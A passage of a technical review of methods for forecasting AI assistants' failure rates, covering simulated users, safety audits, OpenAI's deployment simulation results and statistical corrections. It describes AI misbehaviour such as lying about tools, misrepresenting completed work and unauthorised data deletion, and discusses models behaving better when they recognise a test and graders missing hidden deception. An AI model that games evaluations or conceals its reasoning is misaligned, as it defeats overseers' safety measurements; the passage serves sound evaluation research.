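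Zhou and colleagues also combined measures of behaviour, task outcomes and survey answers into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The language models were too talkative and polite. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Polite expressions appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's.

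More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Index scores tended to rise with general capability in the GPT family, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. A high score also did not guarantee accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest outcome gap, 8.1 points, but one of the lowest index scores, at 60.3. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and had an outcome gap of 17.2 points. A developer estimating a failure rate should therefore check the outcomes directly, as well as how human the conversation looks.

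Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its messages became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its outcome gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

Using real people instead of simulated users doesn't correct a flawed definition of success. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. For the refund assistant, the automatic check would be the better measure, because a customer may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids.

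### Customers with their own goals

Both studies gave participants a goal to pursue. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) did the same, comparing 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones on tasks such as planning a trip. The human participants tended to work step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. But participants with an assigned goal have less reason to lose interest than real customers do.

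Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, including 793 that ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the real conversation up to that point and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

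The simulated messages were 0.09 steps too close to buying for customers who bought, and 0.40 steps too close for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Chen concludes that simulated users don't disengage as real customers do, and that better instructions don't fix this. Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the average error to about a fifth, but the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed.

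Some of that difference would appear even with a perfect simulator. The simulator is given only the conversation so far, while a real customer's next message may already reflect a decision to leave. Among customers with identical histories, those who reply coldly are less likely to buy. If a simulator correctly reproduced the mix of replies, its replies would therefore seem too keen compared with those of eventual non-buyers and too reluctant compared with those of eventual buyers. The average error across all customers doesn't have this problem, so the original simulator's replies were too keen. But prompting greatly reduced that average error, which suggests that it may help more than Chen concludes.

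### Simulators trained on human dialogue

Several recent projects train the simulated user on conversations with real people. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on the users' side of real chats. They then rewarded it for covering the assigned request and for writing messages that a second model, trained to distinguish them from human ones, classified as human. They had to retrain the second model regularly because, when it stayed fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to pass as human by writing longer messages in fewer turns.

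The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations for 46.2% of requests, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to end properly, cover at least 80% of the request, avoid basic errors and pass at least one of three tests of naturalness. More than half of the conversations still failed this standard, so a developer who blamed the assistant for these failures would overestimate its failure rate.

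Other trained simulators are hard to distinguish from people. *TRACER* (2026) reports that human judges who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with more than 98% when a general-purpose model played the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its simulator, with only 9 billion parameters, slightly outscored Claude Opus 5 (65.7 to 64.9) on a broad index of simulation ability. Some evidence suggests that realism also helps in training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants trained with more human-like simulators did better on a benchmark based on real user requests.

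None of these results establishes that an agent would fail as often with the simulator as with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) addresses that question more directly. Its method turns a recorded conversation into a list of instructions about the user's behaviour and style, which any language model can follow. It can also generate users who don't correspond to a particular recording. Kantharuban and Mueller report that the success rates and types of failure with its simulated users match those with real users more closely than other persona-based methods do. They also find that ranking simulators by how human they seem gives a different order from ranking them by outcomes.

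This supports Zhou and colleagues' conclusion but isn't an independent replication, because the main test reuses 483 of their human conversations. When the method imitates a particular participant, it uses that person's whole conversation, including how it ended. Kantharuban and Mueller tried to remove information about the task and outcome, but some may remain. The tests with newly generated users avoid this risk and are more relevant to a developer whose assistant has no users yet.

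### Rates from safety audits

Safety researchers use simulated users to look for rare or harmful behaviour. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model receives a description of a scenario, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls. Another model then scores the conversation for misbehaviour. The auditor is useful for finding problems because it can adapt its messages to draw out a failure, but this also makes it unlike a typical customer.

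Suppose an audit has 50 scenarios with 20 conversations each, and the tested model misbehaves in 120 of the 1,000 conversations. The textbook interval around the 12% failure rate runs from 10% to 14%. If all the failures came from six scenarios in which the model misbehaved every time, an interval that treats each scenario as one observation would run from 3% to 21%. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but it applies to other scenarios that the same researchers might write, explored by the same auditor, and not to the failure rate in deployment.

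The failure rate in an audit can differ greatly from the rate in real use. If situations like those in the audit arise in one of every 10,000 real conversations, and the model misbehaves in 12% of them, these situations cause about 12 failures per million conversations. The total rate could still be higher, because real users may trigger failures that nobody thought to include in the audit.

An audit can still provide evidence that one model misbehaves less than another in the same scenarios. But an adaptive auditor responds to what each model writes, so it may put more pressure on one model than on the other. To estimate how often a model misbehaves in deployment, a developer also needs a realistic mix of situations, which past conversations with real users can supply.

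## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A developer that has already released one model can reuse its users' real messages instead of simulating them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations. The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
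2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have a grader, itself a language model, mark each reply that shows a tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of marked replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

In off-policy evaluation terms, the new model generates actions in states taken from the logs. The grader judges each new reply directly, so the method needs neither importance weights nor a model of what happens next. The developer of the refund assistant could replay logged customer messages to the new assistant and count the replies that issue a forbidden refund, even if the earlier assistant never issued one.

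### What the forecast assumes

Apart from sampling error, the forecast is right if the new model's conversations resemble the old ones. New features, world events and seasons can change what people ask. The prefixes also contain the old model's replies, and users might have written different messages in response to the new model.

The method simulates a single reply, so it can't show how the new model would build on its own earlier mistakes or how users would adapt to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. The method also forecasts the failure rate per reply, which is usually lower than the share of conversations that contain a failure.

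Tools such as web search must respond as they would in reality, because a model may misbehave only after a particular result or error. The grader must also recognise misbehaviour correctly.

The forecasts, however accurate, apply only to the kinds of conversation in the sample. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The checks after release had the same exclusions, so they don't test the forecasts for these uses.

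### Results for four releases

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern deception, such as inventing tool results. In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

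They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

The method did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In 13 comparisons between successive models, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed any prompt.

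The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the 92% among its key points but doesn't mention that it covers only large changes, which nobody can identify before release. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the right direction in 20 and the prompts in 16. Even for the large changes, the success rate is uncertain because there were only 13 cases, and an exact 95% interval runs from 64% to 99.8%.

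The direction of a change in rate is easier to predict than its size because the method compares the two models' simulated rates, and a bias common to both cancels. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates. But a high correlation is easy to achieve when the real rates vary as widely as they did for GPT-5.4, from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. For that release alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates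 are used as the forecast.

The main preregistered test asked whether the simulation beat the previous model's rates for GPT-5.4. For each category, the score was

−[k log p + (1 − k) log(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast and k is the share of real replies that the grader marked. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To calculate a p-value, Williams and colleagues reversed the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the real one did (p = 0.66), so the test gave no support to the claim that the simulation was better overall.

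This score gives common misbehaviour the most influence, so a few categories largely decided the result. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast a rate of 127 per 100,000, but the new rate was 322, which was closer to the previous rate of 268. Without that category, the average would have favoured the simulation. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, forecasting 198 when the new rate was 207 and the previous rate was 65. A test with so few influential categories could easily miss a real advantage.

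Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer in only 3 of the other 9. The first comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories in which a forecast of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded once, in a retrospective test. Williams and colleagues report that the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

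### Revisions to the forecasts

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.4 in a system card (a document that describes a model's safety tests) dated 5 March 2026. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March. They say this was before the release, but their measurement window was due to open seven days after deployment and opened on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. A time-zone difference might explain the discrepancy. Either way, they registered before the window opened.

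After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but the new forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Once they had seen the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the challenging-prompts baseline. They had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. Both corrections made their own method look less good. The June version of the paper gives the results at each stage, as Williams and colleagues recalculated them:

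| Stage | Better than the previous rate | p-value | Better than challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation had no significant advantage over the previous rate at any stage. Its advantage over the challenging prompts was significant in the last row, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

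The April revision didn't improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4.

### Sampling error and the actual errors

The error bars in the paper's charts show one textbook standard error, so they cover only sampling error. For calculator hacking, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In a run of 200,000 replies, the forecast corresponds to about three cases and has a standard error of about 0.9 per 100,000. The real rate corresponds to about 70 cases.

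Williams and colleagues don't report how often the real rates fell within 95% intervals, but their published figures allow an independent check. The interval has to allow for sampling error in both the simulated and the real replies. If n simulated replies and m real replies had the same underlying rate, and the simulated rate was r, the rate among the real replies would fall in the following range about 95% of the time:

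r + z²/(2n) ± z √( r(1/n + 1/m) + z²/(4n²) ), with z = 1.96.

The terms in z²/n adjust for small counts, and the formula leaves out factors of 1 − r because all the rates are close to zero. The calculation below uses m = 700,000, the approximate size of the GPT-5.4 sample. The paper doesn't give the size of the forecasting run, so n = 200,000 is an assumption based on the number of GPT-5.2 conversations. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

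| Category | Forecast | Calculated 95% prediction interval | Real rate | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 0.4 to 4.9 | 35.2 | No |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.2 to 4.3 | 4.6 | No |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 6.4 to 16.8 | 32.1 | No |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 110.4 to 145.9 | 322.3 | No |
| Claims real-world experiences | 15.4 | 10.1 to 22.6 | 34.5 | No |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 27.9 to 47.0 | 63.4 | No |
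| Hate | 25.1 | 18.1 to 34.0 | 39.0 | No |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 311.0 to 368.9 | 246.8 | No |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 77.9 to 108.2 | 110.2 | No |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 1.1 to 7.0 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 4.3 to 13.4 | 12.3 | Yes |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 2.7 to 10.3 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Claims background work | 12.1 | 7.5 to 18.6 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 16.0 to 31.1 | 17.6 | Yes |
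| Mentions being tested | 2.7 | 0.9 to 6.4 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Violence | 11.5 | 7.0 to 17.9 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Misrepresents completed work | 281.2 | 255.8 to 308.5 | 259.1 | Yes |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 7.4 to 18.5 | 11.4 | Yes |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 177.0 to 221.3 | 206.8 | Yes |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 10.5 to 23.2 | 15.9 | Yes |

Only 11 of the 20 real rates fall inside their intervals. About 19 would if sampling error were the only problem. With a forecasting run of 350,000 replies, the intervals would be narrower and only 9 rates would fall inside. Some of the 11 rates fall inside more because their intervals are wide than because the forecasts are accurate. For example, the upper end of the mental-health interval is more than six times the lower end.

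In eight of the nine misses, the real rate was above the interval. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a release decision because they make a model look safer than it is.

Real rates also change over time, which the intervals don't account for. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation between weeks of one model's deployment was larger than the typical difference between successive models, so a forecast could be right for one week and wrong for another. OpenAI's updates to its system prompts may explain part of this variation.

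### Where the largest errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated the effect of outdated conversations from the effect of an unrealistic simulation. After the release, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let F be the original forecast, from GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations. Let S be the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's replies to its own conversations, and let P be the real rate. Then

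F / P = (F / S) × (S / P)

total error = conversation-mix error × environment error

The first ratio keeps the model and the simulation fixed and changes only the conversations. The second keeps the source of the conversations fixed and compares simulated replies with real ones. If one ratio is too high and the other too low, their errors partly cancel, so the forecast can be accurate even when both errors are substantial.

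The largest forecast errors came mainly from the simulation environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

They suspect the main cause was software that differed from the system serving real users, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the model uses its browser. The conversation mix mattered less, probably because the two models served the same product a few months apart. A release with major new features could change the mix much more.

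Before releasing a new model, a developer can check the environment by having the current model replay its own past conversations and comparing the resulting rates with its real ones. The developer can't measure the conversation-mix error until people have used the new model, though more recent prefixes may reduce it.

Public data give an idea of how much less accurate forecasts are when the mix of conversations is outdated. *WildChat* is a collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

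The average doesn't show how much errors differ between categories. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Even with all categories included, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

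WildChat may be more useful for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that also had published scores from the auditing tool Petri, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost the same (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to misbehave, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models.

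### The same grader before and after release

Using one grader throughout makes the forecast and the real rate comparable, but it hides any error that the grader makes both times. Suppose the true rate of misbehaviour is θ. If the grader catches a share s of the bad replies and wrongly marks a share f of the good ones, the measured rate is

sθ + f(1 − θ).

If the true rate of bad replies is 20 per 100,000, a grader that catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 30 good replies per 100,000 gives a measured rate of 46 per 100,000. With a perfect simulation, the measured rate would be 46 both before and after release, so the forecast would look exactly right even though the measured rate is more than twice the true one.

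False alarms can also hide a change. If the true rate doubled to 40, the measured rate would rise only from 46 to 62, a factor of 1.35. Williams and colleagues would not count that increase as a large change in their analysis.

OpenAI has found faults of this kind. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a poor score for hateful content on the challenging prompts, which OpenAI traced to requests to translate hateful text. OpenAI's policies allow such translations. The card also warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause the grader to flag fabricated facts where there are none, and that this may affect GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differently.

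Graders for deception usually need to read the model's reasoning, because the final answer may not show that the model knew a statement was false. If future models reason less openly, a grader could miss the same deception in both the simulation and real use. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning in the WildChat test, the average error for these categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

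### Simulated tools

Tools are hardest to reproduce for *coding agents*, which read files, run commands and change software over hundreds of steps. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 internal sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

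- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, where it could run many commands
- a database of past commands and responses
- access to network services without permission to change anything

They then showed another model, the discriminator, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulation used none of the aids, and in 49.5% when the simulation used all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

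This result doesn't guarantee accurate rates for rare events. Suppose the simulated tools behave correctly except in one session in 1,000, where the real tool would have returned an unusual error. A discriminator that recognised every such session would still mistake the simulated continuation for the real one in 49.95% of pairs. If the agent misbehaves only after that error, the real rate of misbehaviour could be 100 per 100,000 while the simulated rate is zero.

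A discriminator accuracy near 50% doesn't rule out errors much larger than the rate of a rare behaviour. Let δ be the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. The best possible discriminator would identify the real continuation in at least 50% + δ/2 of pairs. The actual discriminator did so in 50.5%, so even if no better one exists, the simulated probability of an event could be wrong by as much as one percentage point, or 1,000 per 100,000. The GPT-5.5 system card puts the rate of serious misbehaviour in similar sessions at about 10 per 100,000. The error could be larger still if a better discriminator would find differences that this one missed.

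The original session is less useful when the new agent takes a different path, because there is no record of how the tools would have responded. Environment models have the same difficulty with actions missing from the logs. Comparing misbehaviour rates directly is more informative than the discriminator test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's rates in simulated and real coding sessions agreed to within roughly their error bars. In that check, the model replayed its own sessions, so the simulator had more relevant records than it would have for a new agent.

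### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will make a forecast too low. Suppose it takes a share a_sim of simulated conversations and a share a_real of real ones for tests. Suppose also that its misbehaviour rate is m₁ when it suspects a test and m₀ when it doesn't, in simulation and reality alike. The resulting bias is

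(a_sim − a_real) × (m₁ − m₀).

Both factors depend on the model under test. A new model may be better than its predecessor at spotting tests, or may change its behaviour more when it spots one.

Williams and colleagues estimated how often GPT-5.2 suspects a test by asking separate copies of it whether a conversation came from one. The copies classified 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests. The difference between simulated and real conversations is about four standard errors, given samples of 224,000 and 300,000, so it is probably not due to chance. But if these figures match what GPT-5.2 itself suspects, the difference would change the forecast by only about 0.3% of its value, even if the model never misbehaved when it suspected a test.

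A direct question may not measure what a model notices while writing a reply, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test. Such statements appeared in 0.007% of simulated replies and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 26.8% in one set of tests for scheming.

In all these comparisons, GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations. A new model would see earlier replies written by another model, and it might treat the difference in style as a sign of a test. If the refund assistant recognised replayed conversations and followed company policy only in those, its forecast failure rate would be close to zero, however many the developer replayed.

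### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI included forecasts in its system cards for GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July. In the GPT-5.5 card, it acknowledged "significant biases" in some estimates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that changes to the simulation had made it infeasible to compare those estimates fairly with the real rates. The paper on GPT-5.4 therefore remains the most complete public comparison of real rates with forecasts made without seeing the outcomes.

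The changes make even the forecasts hard to compare. The GPT-5.5 card predicted 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, while the GPT-5.6 card predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the later card found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when both were simulated with the new method, so most of the fall is probably due to the change in measurement rather than better behaviour.

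The GPT-5.6 card is more careful about sampling error and bias. It reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, which isolates the environment error. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. To judge whether each error could be due to chance, OpenAI used a range that would contain about 90% of the ratios between simulated and real rates if the simulation were perfect. The upper end of the range is

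exp(1.645 √(1/k_sim + 1/k_real)),

where k_sim and k_real are the numbers of marked replies. With 20 marked replies in each sample, a ratio of up to about 1.7 is consistent with chance. Most of the errors for disallowed content fell within this range, but several of those for deception did not. An error within the range could still be a real bias that the sample was too small to detect.

For coding agents, the GPT-5.6 card reports that the discriminator chose the simulated continuation in 42% of pairs, lower than before, though the discriminator was also newer. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. This is some evidence that the method can predict changes in coding agents' behaviour, although part of the simulation started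 from sessions with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. A simulation of its internal Codex work included more than 54,000 cases for GPT-6 Astra. Outside researchers can replay public conversations with the company's models, but they can't check the forecasts against ChatGPT's real rates because ChatGPT conversations are private.

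## Correcting a simulator with real measurements

OpenAI learned how far off its forecasts were by comparing them with real use. A developer who has some real results can also use them to correct the simulator. This requires *paired measurements*, in which the developer tries the same case both in the simulator and in reality. For the refund assistant, a case could be a customer's opening request. The assistant handles it once with the real customer and once with a simulated customer who opens with the same words.

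*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines a small number of pairs with a large number of simulated cases. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for studies in which a machine-learning model predicts an outcome that is expensive to measure. Song, Kluger and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that the PPI estimator for an average closely resembles the difference estimator from survey sampling.

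### The estimate and its variance

Let Y be 1 if the assistant fails on a case in reality and 0 if it doesn't, and let f be the same for the simulator. The developer has n pairs and N further simulated cases. The PPI estimate of the real failure rate θ is

θ̂ = average of f over the N simulated cases + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs.

The first average estimates r, the simulator's long-run failure rate. The second estimates θ − r, the true failure rate minus the simulator's. On average, their sum is r + (θ − r) = θ whatever r is, so the developer doesn't need to know what is wrong with the simulator. If the true rate is 8%, the correction averages +4 percentage points for a simulator with a rate of 4% and −22 points for one with a rate of 30%.

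A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise instead of biased. If all the cases are independent,

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Adding simulated cases shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more pairs. With real cases alone, the variance would be Var(Y)/n. Simulation therefore helps only if Y − f varies less than Y, which requires the simulator to fail on roughly the same cases as the real system. A simulator with exactly the right failure rate doesn't help if its failures are unrelated to the real ones.

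### An example with 400 pairs

Suppose the simulator shows 4% failures over 100,000 cases, and the developer also has 400 pairs:

| | Fails in the simulator | Succeeds in the simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Succeeds in reality | 4 | 364 | 368 |
| Total | 16 | 384 | 400 |

The average difference is (20 − 4)/400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. The difference is +1 or −1 in 24 of the 400 pairs and zero in the rest, so its variance is 24/400 − 0.04² = 0.0584. The variance of the corrected estimate is 0.04 × 0.96/100,000 + 0.0584/400, which gives a standard error of 1.21 percentage points.

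| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | 4% | 3.9% to 4.1% |
| 400 real cases alone | 8% | 5.3% to 10.7% |
| Simulator corrected with the 400 pairs | 8% | 5.6% to 10.4% |

The corrected interval is far wider than the simulator's own because it includes the uncertainty about the simulator's bias. It is only slightly narrower than the interval from the real cases alone. Without a simulator, the developer would need about 503 real cases to get the same precision, so the 100,000 simulated conversations replace about 103 real ones, or about a fifth. Running a million simulated conversations would hardly narrow the interval further, since sampling error in the simulations accounts for only 0.3% of the remaining variance.

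The simulator helps by showing whether the paired cases were unusually hard or easy. In the example, the simulated failure rate was 4% on both the paired cases and the rest, so the estimate stayed at the measured rate of 8%. If the simulated rate had been 5% on the paired cases, they would probably have been harder than average, and the estimate would have been 7%.

### Weighting the simulator

PPI can do worse than real cases alone. If the simulator decided each result by tossing a coin, the corrected interval would still be centred correctly on average, but it would be more than twice as wide as the interval from the 400 real cases. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the simulator a weight λ:

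θ̂ = average of Y over the pairs + λ × (average of f over the N cases − average of f over the pairs).

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The expression in brackets averages zero, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. Its variance is

Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n + λ² Var(f) (1/n + 1/N),

where Cov(Y, f) is the covariance of the real and simulated results. This is smallest when

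λ = [N/(N + n)] × Cov(Y, f)/Var(f),

and the variance is then

[Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ² N/(N + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results on the same case. With unlimited simulation, the share of real trials saved is ρ². A correlation of 0.3 saves 9%, 0.5 saves 25% and 0.9 saves 81%.

In the example, the correlation is 0.50 and the best weight is 0.70. With that weight, the interval becomes 5.7% to 10.3%, and the saving rises from a fifth to a quarter. The developer has to estimate the weight from the pairs, which adds a little error. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats using real cases alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2) in absolute value, where n is the number of pairs. That threshold is 0.05 with 400 pairs and 0.24 with 20.

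For yes-or-no failures, a simulator with the wrong failure rate also has a limited correlation with reality. If 4% of simulated cases fail and 8% of real ones do, the simulator must miss at least half of the real failures. The correlation then can't exceed 0.69, and the saving can't exceed 48%. Some studies of robot simulators report correlations near 0.98, but these don't indicate the saving because they compare average success rates across policies, not results on individual cases.

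### Control variates in self-driving tests

Simulation specialists call the weighted method *control variates*. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to self-driving cars at NVIDIA, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives so that each real event has a simulated counterpart. The team estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle from 138 of these pairs, recorded at intersections, and 781 further simulated events. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate was 83% lower than with the 138 real events alone. Real driving alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision.

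This is close to the best possible result with so few simulations. N/(N + n) was only 0.85, so even a perfect correlation would have reduced the variance by only 85%. But average distance is probably easy to reproduce when the simulator starts from a recording of the same drive. In a second test, Luo and colleagues used a simulator that needs little computing power to predict the results of a more demanding one in which other cars react. For the share of intersection scenes that came within a second of a collision, the correlation was about 0.43. With their 565 pairs and 1,320 further cases, the formula gives a variance reduction of only 13%.

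A third test measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation was 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 pairs to learn a better prediction of the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that matching the precision without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but this leaves out the 50 tests used for learning. The variance they report fell by about 6%. Learning such a prediction is more worthwhile when the data come from elsewhere, as some did in their driving tests.

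### SureSim

The intervals so far assume that the estimate follows a bell curve. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method designed to give intervals that are valid for any number of trials. It requires only that each score lies between known limits.

The 90% interval comes from a betting argument. For each possible value m of the average score, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on one result after another, at odds that would be fair if m were the true average. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. The interval contains every value of m for which the gambler never reaches $10.

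Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Further simulated objects came from a public collection. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. To reduce noise in the simulated scores, they averaged 20 runs from slightly different starting positions.

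They tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. They ran each analysis on 100 random selections of 60 pairs.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
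| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easiest positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

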